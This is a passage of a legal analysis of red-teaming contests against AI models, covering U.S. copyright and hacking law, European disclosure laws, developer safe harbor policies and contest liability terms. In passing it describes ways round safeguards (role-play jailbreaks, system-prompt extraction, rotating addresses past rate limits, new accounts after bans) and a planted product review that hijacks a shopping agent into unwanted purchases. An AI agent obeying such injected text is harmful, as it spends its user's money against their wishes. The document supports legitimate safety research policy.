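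An open model, which a host can download and run, is the nearest AI equivalent to a voting machine on a table. The AI Village did something similar with OLMo at DEF CON in 2024. A commercial chatbot stays on the developer's servers, and customers can only use it remotely. This difference was central when researchers asked for their own exemption.

### The AI research exemption that the Copyright Office refused

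Jonathan Weiss filed the original petition, which sought permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to study bias. HackerOne and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, supported Weiss but wanted the permission to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including tests for discrimination, copyright infringement and sexual imagery. A group of academic researchers joined them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

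An association of app developers, several groups representing creators, and the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the request. The disc organisations pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and players, so an exemption for AI might let people bypass the copy protection on films. This concern had some basis, because the supporters' draft covered programs on any device "on which an AI system operates".

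In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register narrowed the exemption request to generative AI systems that companies offer as online services and that researchers test without the operator's permission. The supporters' draft had required either a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission. That would have done little for people testing online services, since those with permission would not need an exemption and those without it would not qualify.

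The Register accepted that some programs in these systems were probably copyrighted and that the research was likely to be lawful under copyright law. She recommended refusing the exemption because, in her view, the companies' control over their own services obstructed the researchers, and she was not persuaded that section 1201 did. An exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

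The evidence supported the Register of Copyrights on this point. Researchers testing jailbreaks had left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of their main experiment partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. Midjourney, an image generator, had banned a researcher who was studying whether it reproduced copyrighted images. The researcher opened two more accounts, which Midjourney also banned, and still completed the project. These cases showed that companies can make research difficult, but not that anybody had given up a project for fear of section 1201. Such evidence is hard to collect because researchers who are frightened off may never publish anything about it. The Register said that supporters did not necessarily need examples of threatened lawsuits, but she gave weight to the lack of any concrete case.

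She also examined the methods the researchers used and concluded that section 1201 probably did not apply to them.

**New accounts.** A login system is a real access control, but a banned researcher who opens another account or borrows a colleague's enters a valid password, and the system lets her in as designed. Most federal district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.

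**Rate limits** restrict how many requests a user can send within a given time. The Register reasoned that, unlike access controls, they require the user to hold back rather than supply something. Researchers deal with these limits by waiting longer after each error message, a method OpenAI's own documentation explains, or by rotating internet addresses so that requests seem to come from different places. The Register thought rotating addresses probably fell outside the section too, although she had little evidence about it.

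**Jailbreak prompts.** Developers restrict models with filters, hidden instructions and training. None of these requires a user to enter a key, and a nearly endless variety of ordinary prompts will pass through them. The Register added that even if these safeguards count as locks, a jailbreak does not disable them. In one example, a chatbot refused a question about malware, then answered it as part of a role-play. The record did not show that the system processed the second prompt differently from any other. The Register also concluded that a model's original training is unlikely to be an effective lock, because fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own data, can weaken the safeguards by accident.

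The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency the Register must consult, agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. It argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its behaviour, would circumvent a lock. The Register disagreed, but NTIA's example is still the most difficult one for her position. A system prompt, unlike the answer an ordinary jailbreak produces, exists before the attack. It may also be copyrighted, and the developer has tried to keep it from users. A host that pays for extracted system prompts would therefore be sensible to get the developer's written permission.

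NTIA also suggested reading the existing exemption for security research to include some trustworthiness research, arguing that biased output could be a security flaw. The Register declined, partly because nobody had asked for this through the proper procedure. She also had "significant reservations" about an exemption for tests on servers that researchers have no right to use. She worried that heavy testing might affect a company's ability to offer free or cheap services, since running an AI model costs money.

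The Librarian adopted the recommendation, and the final rule that the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) prepared took effect on October 28, 2024. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the Register's reasoning but regretted that she refused an exemption. A researcher whom a company threatens under section 1201 therefore has no exemption, though she can now cite the Register's analysis, which may persuade a judge but does not bind one. The Register also wrote that she was not approving the conduct, only placing it outside section 1201. Still, a narrow exemption might have left contestants worse off, because it could have implied that every jailbreak outside its terms was illegal, which the Register gave as a reason for refusing.

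Breaking into a login system could still violate both section 1201 and the CFAA. The Center also expects section 1201 to keep prohibiting people from breaking encryption or copy protection for AI research that has no security purpose. That would cover a contestant who decrypts a model file to study its biases. Section 1201 also restricts supplying tools to break such protections, and the exemptions granted every three years do not cover this.

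Techdirt's collection of posts *dmca 1201* reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed a section 1201 claim by Google against a company that scraped Google's search results, but had left Google free to refile. The case was not about AI testing, but it suggests that large companies will try to use section 1201 against unwanted automated access to their websites.

### The 2027 round of exemptions

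The next Section 1201 exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives August 24, 2026, as the deadline for petitions. On October 28, the office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which will get a fuller review. The office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the renewal categories, so that exemption seems likely to continue.

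An AI research exemption would need a new petition because the last round granted none that could be renewed. The Copyright Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions, along with the contested one on medical devices, into ten classes. Its overview of the round names only a class on repair, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption. Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to submit their first evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Anyone who has repeated the AI request would need better evidence than in 2024 that section 1201 itself hinders the research, such as a project that a researcher abandoned after a threat under that section.

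### Britain, Belgium and Portugal

Online arenas attract contestants from many countries, who have to follow their own country's laws as well as those where the target is. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Good motives are no defence. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, and fined him £400. He had donated through a tsunami appeal's website, begun to suspect that it was a fraud, and tested it.

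British security companies and researchers have campaigned for a statutory defence. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at one for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities and meet certain safeguards. His statement gives no protection in court, so a British contestant should get permission unless Parliament has put such a defence into force. The testing defence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 would not help, because it concerns illegal content.

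Belgium already has a statutory protection, now part of its cybersecurity law of April 26, 2024, that can cover a researcher who tests a system without permission. To qualify, she must have no fraudulent or harmful intent and do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the vulnerability. She must send a brief report within 24 hours of finding it and a full one within 72 hours, both to the organisation responsible and to the national cybersecurity authority. She also needs the authority's consent before publishing.

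Portugal added a similar protection to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025. To qualify, a researcher must act to find and report vulnerabilities that she did not create, report them immediately, and keep her tests proportionate. She may not use methods such as phishing, password theft and attacks that overload a service. She must keep any data she obtains confidential and delete it within ten days after the vulnerability is fixed. She may not seek an economic advantage from the work, apart from her normal professional pay.

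These laws protect researchers more firmly than the American charging policy does, because courts have to apply them. But their conditions suit a lone researcher reporting a bug better than they suit a contest. In Portugal, it is unclear whether a prize counts as normal professional pay. In Belgium, a contestant could face legal difficulty if the host publishes attacks without the authority's agreement. Gray Swan planned in 2025 to publish attacks 30 days after an event.

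Both laws also protect the search for vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. An indirect prompt injection that makes an agent leak email probably qualifies, but a chatbot's tendency to give women worse career advice probably does not, even though it may be important. European law therefore leaves out much the same model flaws as the American policy. Neither country's law prevents an American company or prosecutor from bringing a case under American law when the target is a server in Virginia.

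### One attack under three kinds of permission

The contestant with the product review noticed that the shopping agent's browser tool would open files outside the store. Her legal position depends mostly on who owns the system and what the owner has agreed to.

If the host runs the model on its own machines, it can authorise the attack, and the competition's scope determines what an entrant may do. If the scope includes the browser tool, she can use it to open files. If she reads files that the scope puts off limits, she may be exceeding her authorised access even after *Van Buren*. The host should also check the model's licence, because controlling the machine does not give it the copyright owner's authority. If it rents its servers from a cloud company, it also needs to follow that company's rules on security testing.

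When contestants attack a vendor's service, the vendor usually controls both the computers and the copyright, so a single written permission can deal with both the American hacking statute and the copyright statute. The permission should come from the vendor itself and say whether contestants may send automated requests, open several accounts or extract the system prompt. It would not cover other customers' private data or another company's payment service that the agent uses.

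If she attacks a vendor's service without permission, the details of her conduct matter much more. If she opens an ordinary account and tries a jailbreak that affects only her own session, federal charges are unlikely and section 1201 probably does not apply. The vendor can still ban her or sue her for breaking its terms. If she opens a second account after a ban, section 1201 probably still does not apply, but her position under the CFAA is weaker because she now knows the vendor wants her to stay away. A written demand to stop would weaken it further.

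If she puts the review on the live shop, other customers' agents may read it and start buying garden gnomes. She would then find it harder to say that she designed the test to avoid harm, and she might lose the benefit of the charging policy. She would do better to ask the vendor for permission and a test store before she begins, although the vendor can refuse.

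## Safe harbor promises and what they cover

A developer can close a contestant's account or sue her for breaking its terms of service, even when her jailbreak is not a crime. A safe harbor promise from the developer can protect her from both.

Losing the account is often the more immediate worry, because a researcher may need it for the rest of her work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so it is hard to judge how common this was. Suspended researchers could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company could also block their credit cards and email addresses.

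Some terms were openly threatening. Midjourney warned users that if their deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A researcher has to generate some copies to show that an image generator copies film characters, so she might reasonably have thought the warning applied to her.

Longpre and colleagues described researchers who chose milder attacks than the ones they thought important, or who shared findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with their research, so it leaves out anyone who did no research because of the terms.

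### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue researchers, and a technical one, which is a promise not to close their accounts. They asked for both because neither promise is much use if the company can still impose the other penalty.

Under the legal safe harbor, the company would not threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and make no claim under section 1201. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research, but only for that research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

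In return for safe harbor, the researcher would test only the listed systems, promptly report what she found, and keep it confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she came across other people's data, she would stop testing, report it, and delete her copies.

The proposal is broader than a traditional bug bounty promise because it covers any behaviour the company's usage policy forbids. Getting a model to write hate speech would count as research, just as finding a way into a server would. Longpre and colleagues also insisted that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. A company embarrassed by a finding has a reason to decide that the finder behaved badly.

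No company can stop a prosecutor from charging testers or make it lawful to generate illegal images. Longpre and colleagues thought governments might have to pass laws to protect testers from criminal charges.

Under the technical safe harbor, the developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. In one of two ways Longpre and colleagues suggested to run it, a university or nonprofit vouches for researchers beforehand and gives them access through its own keys, the codes that identify who is using a developer's service. The institution is responsible for any misuse the developer traces to those keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as a similar go-between for researchers studying Meta's user data. A weakness of this arrangement is that a developer might accept only a few friendly partners.

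The alternative is an appeals process with published criteria and, ideally, an independent reviewer. If the reviewer found that a suspended researcher had acted in good faith, the company would restore her account. Longpre and colleagues gave 30 days as an example of a fair time limit. That may suit an academic project, but a contestant in a three-week competition who waited that long would get her account back after the prizes had been awarded.

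### What seven developers offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers and found that none offered the full legal safe harbor. OpenAI came closest. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its existing promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the limits of both terms were unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, and each reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

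Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its service if researchers reported any violations immediately, but it made no explicit promise not to sue. Longpre and colleagues found no safe harbor at Google, Inflection or Midjourney. Among the companies they surveyed, they found evidence of an appeals process for penalised users only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Several of the same researchers wrote that brief, and it drew on the same survey, so it is weak evidence about what had changed since the letter.

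### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) published a ready-made promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It supplements the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which HackerOne introduced in 2022 for conventional security research. A company can adopt either or both.

A company that adopts the AI version begins by recognising good-faith AI research as authorised. This includes tests of unintended outputs and safety bypasses, which the Justice Department's charging policy may not protect. Someone who shows that a chatbot gives women worse career advice could therefore have the company's permission even if they found no security flaw.

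HackerOne says in its guidance that adopting its safe harbor does not change a programme's scope. A company could display the safe harbor badge and still list only its website as a target, so a contestant needs to check that the scope includes the model or agent she wants to attack.

The company also agrees not to take legal action over the research. The promise covers the company's own claims, including breach of contract, but does not bind its customers or suppliers.

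The safe harbor HackerOne announced also includes a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service. If the terms forbid users to ask for malware, for example, a researcher could ask for it to test the model's safeguards, but she could not use the malware. The announcement does not mention keeping accounts open, so the exemption seems to fall short of a technical safe harbor. A company's automatic moderation might still suspend her account. She could argue that the company had waived the rule she broke, but she would not have access to her account in the meantime.

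The company also promises to support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorised research. For example, if a test exposes a customer's address and the customer sues the researcher, the company might confirm that it had authorised her work, which is roughly what the 2024 proposal asked for. HackerOne does not say that this support includes paying legal bills or damages. That would require an indemnity, which a contestant should not assume she has.

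A safe harbor promise covers only AI systems that the company adopting it owns or controls. An online shop that builds an agent on another developer's model can authorise attacks on its own part of the product, but it probably cannot waive the developer's terms.

HackerOne's guidance bars a company from retroactively withdrawing the safe harbor once it applies to a piece of research. The company also should not decide alone whether the research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to best practices and standards.

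These rules are better for researchers than "sole discretion" because a researcher can argue that she met a shared standard even if the company disagrees. But HackerOne names no arbitrator, so a serious dispute could still end up in court. It also says that the safe harbor never applied if there is clear evidence of bad faith, so a company that wants to escape its promise could claim to have such evidence.

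HackerOne has a commercial interest in its AI safe harbor. It offers the safe harbor to its customers, sells AI red teaming, and tells companies that researchers may prefer programmes with its badge. Where companies adopt it, the standard promise still saves researchers from interpreting a different policy for each one. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI one.

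### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms in 2026

Anthropic's public terms are still similar to those Longpre and colleagues found in 2024. In the bug bounty terms it published in May 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy "in our sole determination". The programme covers only Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models".

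Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks but makes no clear promise that covers how they found them. The company would look foolish if it sued someone for answering its own request, but without a clear safe harbor, that person has to rely on the company's good sense.

HackerOne's record of the May 2026 terms leaves the entries for both of HackerOne's safe harbors blank, so it does not indicate that Anthropic has adopted the AI version. The record for an older Anthropic programme, which closed to new reports the same day, shows the Gold Standard Safe Harbor as enabled. But that programme's text left good faith to Anthropic's "sole determination", which HackerOne says companies should not do. A researcher could not easily have told whether the programme's text or the safe harbor would prevail.

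Under one condition of Anthropic's safe harbor, researchers may not reveal a vulnerability to a third party, including an outside contest host, until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can. A contestant who gives the host an exploit for Claude Code, as Pwn2Own's rules would require, might therefore lose the safe harbor unless Anthropic has agreed to the arrangement.

Anthropic is more generous about attacks that transfer, and says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. It also says that if it changes the policy, the old version will still apply to vulnerabilities already disclosed. The old version may not protect a contestant who has found a vulnerability but not yet reported it when the policy changes. HackerOne's rule against retroactive withdrawal would protect her better, because it applies to the research itself.

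OpenAI has opened more of its model flaws to public testing through a Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts indirect prompt injections that make someone's agent do something harmful or leak data, provided the attack works at least half the time. The gnome review might qualify if OpenAI counts unwanted garden gnomes as a harm. Anthropic's bounty terms do not mention this kind of attack, so it is unclear whether the company would treat a hijacked agent as a fault in its code or as a matter of model responses.

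The Safety Bug Bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks. It accepts reports of ways to evade account suspensions and bans, but this probably does not mean that a banned researcher may keep testing.

According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme follows the rules of OpenAI's existing security bounty, with some additions, so contestants can look for OpenAI's legal promise in the security bounty's rules. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported at that bounty's launch that OpenAI would deny safe harbor to anyone who used extortion or threats. Researchers also had to keep findings confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

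OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but only from people they have admitted to their programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first accepted applicant who found a single prompt that made the model answer five questions about dangerous biology. Applicants could test the model in only one product. Anthropic ran an invite-only jailbreak bounty in 2025 and took applications for the next one. People who get into these programmes have the developer's direct permission, which is better than a general safe harbor, but the developer chooses its own critics.

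The rewards also suggest that OpenAI puts a much higher price on security holes than on safety problems. SecurityWeek gives a maximum of $7,500 for reports to the safety bounty, while exceptional security findings can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to the 2024 proposal. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the safety chapter, which concerns the most capable models, agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to those models and to refrain from "legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing or for publishing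 their findings.

The evaluators must meet conditions much like those in the American proposal. They must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

This protection combines a legal promise with a technical one, and it limits the developer's control over publication. But it covers only evaluators whom the developer has selected under published criteria. Members of the public do not qualify by entering a contest, even if the contest targets the same model. A host that wants this protection for its contestants would have to ask the developer to treat them as external evaluators, or to offer them the same terms in the contest rules.

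### What if a criminal claims to be a researcher?

Developers have a fair reason to hesitate over these promises. A researcher who asks a model how to make a nerve agent may type exactly what a poisoner would, and once a safe harbor exists, the poisoner can also claim to be doing research.

Longpre and colleagues replied that the legal promise should depend on what people do, not on what they call themselves. They borrowed this argument from an earlier proposal to protect research on social media. Someone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules does not meet the promise's conditions, and a court can examine that conduct afterwards. Falsely claiming to be a researcher would therefore give the poisoner no extra protection. This seems right for lawsuits, and a breach-of-contract claim is unlikely to deter someone planning a murder, with or without the promise.

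The reply is less convincing for accounts. A later review cannot undo a dangerous answer from the model, so a company has good reason to block some requests immediately. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that researchers register first, giving their names, affiliations, account keys, research topics and dates.

If the company's system later flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. Otherwise, they would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, whether her requests matched her stated topics and dates, and whether she had broken the disclosure rules. If they were still worried, they could suspend the account and contact her supervisor, and she could appeal. An impostor would therefore need the backing of a real institution.

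This would work reasonably well for a doctoral student, but many contestants have no institution to vouch for them. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge required only that each person register once. A host could vouch for contestants if it checked their identities, registered the topics with the developer, and took responsibility for the keys. That effort would make sense for a contest about biological weapons but would be excessive for one about homework tutors, because an impostor would gain only a finished essay.

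The developers' invite-only bounties also guard against impostors, because the company vets participants before they start. But they give researchers less independence than Longpre and colleagues wanted. Researchers had told Longpre and colleagues that they had a strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped people get into its access programmes. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the balance between wider research and the risk of misuse needed more empirical study.

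### When the host, developer and cloud provider are separate companies

Suppose the host of the shopping contest built the mock store, rents servers from a cloud provider, and pays a developer for access to the model. Each company can make promises only about its own legal claims and services.

The host's promise is the easiest to get. The host can authorise attacks on its platform and the store, agree not to sue contestants who stay within the scope, and say how it will decide disputes about good faith.

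The developer's promise needs more care because every contestant's attack may reach the model through the host's account. The contestants don't have their own accounts at risk, but several hundred people sending jailbreaks through one account will look like abuse. If the developer's automatic system suspends the account, the whole contest stops. The host should therefore get the developer to authorise the attacks, waive the relevant parts of its usage policy, and exempt the account from suspension for attacks within the scope. The host also needs a contact at the developer who can restore the account within hours.

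The developer should promise the contestants directly that it won't sue them. A private agreement between the developer and the host might protect only the host, and a contestant can't rely on terms she has never seen. The host can solve this by publishing the promise with the contest rules. The promise should also state when it ends, because some contestants will want to test their attacks again after the closing date.

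A developer's safe harbor usually does not cover the cloud provider. Anthropic, for example, excludes systems that its service providers own or operate, even if they appear under an Anthropic web address. The host should ask the cloud provider to permit the testing and not to shut down the servers over attacks within the scope. If contestants only send text to a model, the provider's ordinary terms may be enough. If an agent can run code on the rented servers, the host should get written permission. If the host buys model access through the cloud provider instead of from the developer, the provider may be the one that can suspend the account, so the promise to keep it open must come from the provider.

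The agent may also use tools from other companies. OpenAI requires people who test MCP servers to obey the terms of any third parties involved, so OpenAI's permission does not protect a contestant whose attack breaks a payment company's rules. The host can build an imitation of the payment service or get the payment company's permission too.

Contestants may still find flaws in products that nobody expected them to reach. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a useful rule for bounty reports that affect another company. GitHub may share details that do not identify the finder, but only after telling the finder and getting the other company's written commitment not to sue or contact the police over the report. A contest host could adopt the same rule. If the other company refuses, the host must either leave the flaw unreported or expose the contestant to legal action. The host can avoid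 some of these conflicts by asking the companies most likely to be affected for the commitment before the contest opens.

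## Who is liable when an attack causes harm

A safe harbor limits what a company may do to a contestant, but it doesn't compensate a stranger whose files her attack deletes. The stranger can still sue whoever seems responsible, and the contest's written terms affect who ultimately pays.

The clauses that matter most are waivers and indemnities. In a waiver, or release, the contestant gives up her own claims against the host. If an exploit ruins her laptop at the contest, the waiver is meant to stop her from suing the host. In an indemnity, she promises to cover the host's losses when somebody else makes a claim. The host can then pass the cost to her if the exploit ruins someone else's laptop and the owner sues the host.

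### Four kinds of loss

The most obvious loss is damage to a bystander's system, such as deleted files or a computer that no longer starts. A hijacked agent can also cost its owner money without damaging anything, by buying things the owner doesn't want. Courts in many countries are more reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss than for damaged property.

A contest can also expose personal data. For the Copilot bonus at Pwn2Own Berlin, the Zero Day Initiative filled a business account with material for contestants to steal, so they didn't need to attack a real company's mail. If an attack reached real mail, the people named in it might have claims under privacy law against both the contestant and the company that held the data.

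An attack can leak after the contest. A Pwn2Own winner must immediately hand over a working exploit and a paper explaining it, and both become Trend Micro's property. Trend Micro then discloses the vulnerabilities to the vendors. If criminals later use the exploit, a victim would have to show who leaked it. That would be difficult because there would be copies in several places, and the criminals might have found the same vulnerability themselves.

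Finally, the contestant herself may be harmed. Her equipment may fail, or she may spend days reading material that upsets her. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI systems, required entrants to its *Counter-terrorism Bias Bounty* to be adults and to read a waiver first because of the sensitive subject. A waiver can warn people and protect the host from a lawsuit, but it doesn't make the material less upsetting. Letting contestants skip a task without losing their place would probably help them more.

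### Pwn2Own's liability terms

Trend Micro's rules for Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 put nearly all of these losses on the contestants. By entering, contestants release Trend Micro from liability for loss or damage "of any kind" to themselves "or any other person". The release covers injury and death, and it applies even if the contest was only a partial or indirect cause. Contestants also agree to indemnify Trend Micro against "any and all claims by third parties relating to the Contest, without limitation".

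The indemnity has no upper limit, applies even if the contestant did nothing wrong, and has no exception for Trend Micro's own mistakes. Suppose a technician accidentally connects the contest network to the conference centre's ticketing system, and a contestant who follows every rule runs an exploit that shuts the ticketing system down. If the conference centre sues Trend Micro, the clause, read literally, makes the contestant pay for the technician's mistake. The bill could easily exceed the $40,000 she might have won for breaking into Claude Code.

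On the same reading, a contestant could have to cover a victim's claim against Trend Micro if her exploit leaks, because the claim would arguably still "relate to" the contest. This is an odd result, since she has handed over the exploit and cannot control how Trend Micro or the vendor stores it.

Under a separate clause, Trend Micro takes no responsibility for faults in networks, servers or software, for human error in running the contest, or for damage to any computer that results from taking part. The contestant "assumes liability" for injuries that participation causes or that someone claims it caused. The clause does not specify whose injuries it covers, so Trend Micro could argue that it covers a bystander's.

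German law governs the Berlin rules. Trend Micro uses the same release and indemnity for its later 2026 contest, but Irish law governs that one, so the same words may have a different effect there.

These terms shift risk onto the contestant, whereas a safe harbor such as HackerOne's promises to support researchers. At Pwn2Own, the contestant gives up her claims and agrees to pay if someone else sues the company. Even generous safe harbors usually don't commit the company to pay if someone else sues the researcher. GitHub, for example, promises not to sue good-faith researchers, but tells them it cannot offer to "defend, indemnify, or otherwise protect" them from third parties.

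### How prompt competitions divide the risk

Prompt Labs' *HackAPrompt 2023 Challenge Rules* (2023) governed a two-week contest in which people tried to trick language models with text. The company disclaimed liability for any loss connected with the contest, including loss caused by its own negligence. Contestants entered at their own risk and acknowledged that a model might produce offensive text.

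Unlike Trend Micro, Prompt Labs did not ask contestants to indemnify it. A contestant bore the loss if her own computer failed, but the agreement did not make her pay if a bystander sued Prompt Labs. This left her with much less risk than an indemnity would have, because she could estimate the value of her laptop but not the size of a stranger's claim. Maryland law governed the agreement, and disputes went to binding arbitration there, which would be inconvenient for an entrant in Manila.

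Prompt Labs also planned to publish every submission. It would remove contestants' email addresses and account details, but not personal information they had typed into their prompts. A contestant can accept that risk for her own phone number, but her consent does not bind a neighbour whose number she types in.

Gray Swan's terms vary by event. A 2025 version of its Arena terms bars entrants from recovering "any type of damages" from Gray Swan but contains no general indemnity. Its small contest at DEF CON 33 also bound contestants to Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024). That document, written mainly for business customers, does include a general indemnity.

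That indemnity is narrower than Pwn2Own's. A user must cover claims that arise from her negligence, wilful misconduct or unauthorised use of the service, and claims that her data or the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. If Gray Swan left a server open and a bystander sued, a contestant who had behaved properly would probably owe nothing. Gray Swan limits most of its own liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid it in the previous six months, so the limit for a contestant who entered for free is $100.

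Some events do not publish liability terms with their rules. The mobile industry association GSMA's published rules for its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* cover sessions, judging and disqualification but not who pays for harm. The public rules for the generative AI challenges at NIST, the US standards agency, also have no liability clause, and entrants receive the full participation agreement during registration. Contestants should ask for any unpublished terms before spending weeks on an attack.

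### US federal prize competitions

When a US agency runs a contest under 15 U.S.C. 3719, the general law on federal prize competitions, registered participants must "assume any and all risks". They must also waive claims against the government for injury, death, damage and loss of property, revenue or profits, even if the government was negligent. The only exception in that provision is for wilful misconduct. These terms come from FindLaw's copy of the statute as it stood in January 2024.

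The waiver also protects the government's "related entities", which include contractors, suppliers and cooperating parties. Agencies that run AI contests often rely on companies for models and computing power. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), for example, confirms that the agency ran that contest under this statute, with AI companies supplying technology to the teams. Those companies probably count as related entities, so a team that lost work when a supplier's service failed may have had no claim against the supplier.

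The statute also requires participants to obtain liability insurance or show that they could pay claims, in amounts the head of the agency sets. The insurance must cover third parties' claims for death, injury, property damage or loss, and the government's claims for damage to its property. For third-party claims, the policy must name the government as an additional insured, and participants must agree to indemnify the government.

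An agency can waive the insurance requirement, but the director of the White House science office then has to list the waiver and explain it. The indemnity is in the same paragraph as the insurance requirement, so a full waiver seems to remove the statutory duty to indemnify too. This is an inference from how Congress arranged the text, and an agency might still put an indemnity in its own terms. A student entering a federal contest may need to buy a policy unless the agency has waived the paragraph, so she has reason to check.

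Congress protected participants in one respect by barring agencies from making them waive claims over an agency's unauthorised use or disclosure of their intellectual property, trade secrets or confidential business information. This protection had some value for DARPA's finalists, who had to hand over their systems' source code, although they also had to publish most of that code within two weeks of the final.

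The statutory terms are harsh but more orderly than Pwn2Own's. Participants know in advance how much insurance they need, and an insurer may pay the claim. Trend Micro's Pwn2Own rules require an unlimited promise and do not mention insurance.

### What the terms cannot do

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. The conference centre in the ticketing example has not signed Pwn2Own's rules, so it can sue the contestant, Trend Micro or both, whatever the two have agreed between themselves. Under section 823 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, a person who intentionally or negligently and unlawfully injures someone's life, body, health, freedom, property "or another right" must compensate the victim, even if they have no contract with each other. The list does not include money as such, so a bystander who has lost only money may need another basis for a claim, such as the breach of a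 law meant to protect people like him.

German law also restricts standard terms, which a company writes in advance for many people. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2018) explains that these terms cannot exclude liability for gross negligence, which means ignoring precautions that should have been obvious to anyone. The rule formally protects consumers, but German courts also use it as a guide for business contracts, so such exclusions are mostly invalid in those contracts too.

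Trend Micro's release has no exception for gross negligence, so part of it is probably unenforceable. German courts usually strike out an unlawful standard term completely rather than trim it to the lawful part. Trend Micro could then be liable even for ordinary negligence, which a narrower release might have excluded.

A contestant could also challenge the indemnity. Under German law, people normally owe damages only when they are at fault, but this clause makes a contestant who did nothing wrong pay without limit for what may be the host's mistake. A court could well find that unreasonable. No court appears to have ruled on Pwn2Own's terms, so this is an inference from general German contract law.

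A hobbyist is more likely to count as a consumer than a professional who enters for an employer, so she has a stronger claim to consumer protection. HackerOne requires its members to represent that they are self-employed or work for a business, which would make it harder for them to claim that protection later. Pwn2Own's entrants include companies and professional teams, and the business rules seem more likely to apply to them.

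American courts are generally more willing to enforce a waiver of ordinary negligence. Maryland's courts, for example, usually enforce one, except in cases of intentional harm or gross negligence. Prompt Labs's broad disclaimer would therefore probably defeat a claim over a crashed laptop. The disclaimer might not protect the company if it had knowingly sent contestants a file that destroyed their data.

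### When a host is negligent

A bystander who sues a host would usually have to prove negligence. Courts frame the test differently, but they normally ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the host took reasonable precautions, and whether its failure to do so caused the loss.

It is becoming easier to prove that harm from indirect prompt injection was foreseeable. These attacks succeeded against every model in Gray Swan's 2026 competition, so a host could hardly argue that nobody expected hidden text to hijack an agent. A host could more plausibly argue that it did not foresee an agent escaping through a zero-day in well-maintained software, although the escapes of 2026 have weakened that argument too.

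Whether a precaution was reasonable depends on its burden and on the harm it might prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 American case about a runaway barge. A party that omits a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

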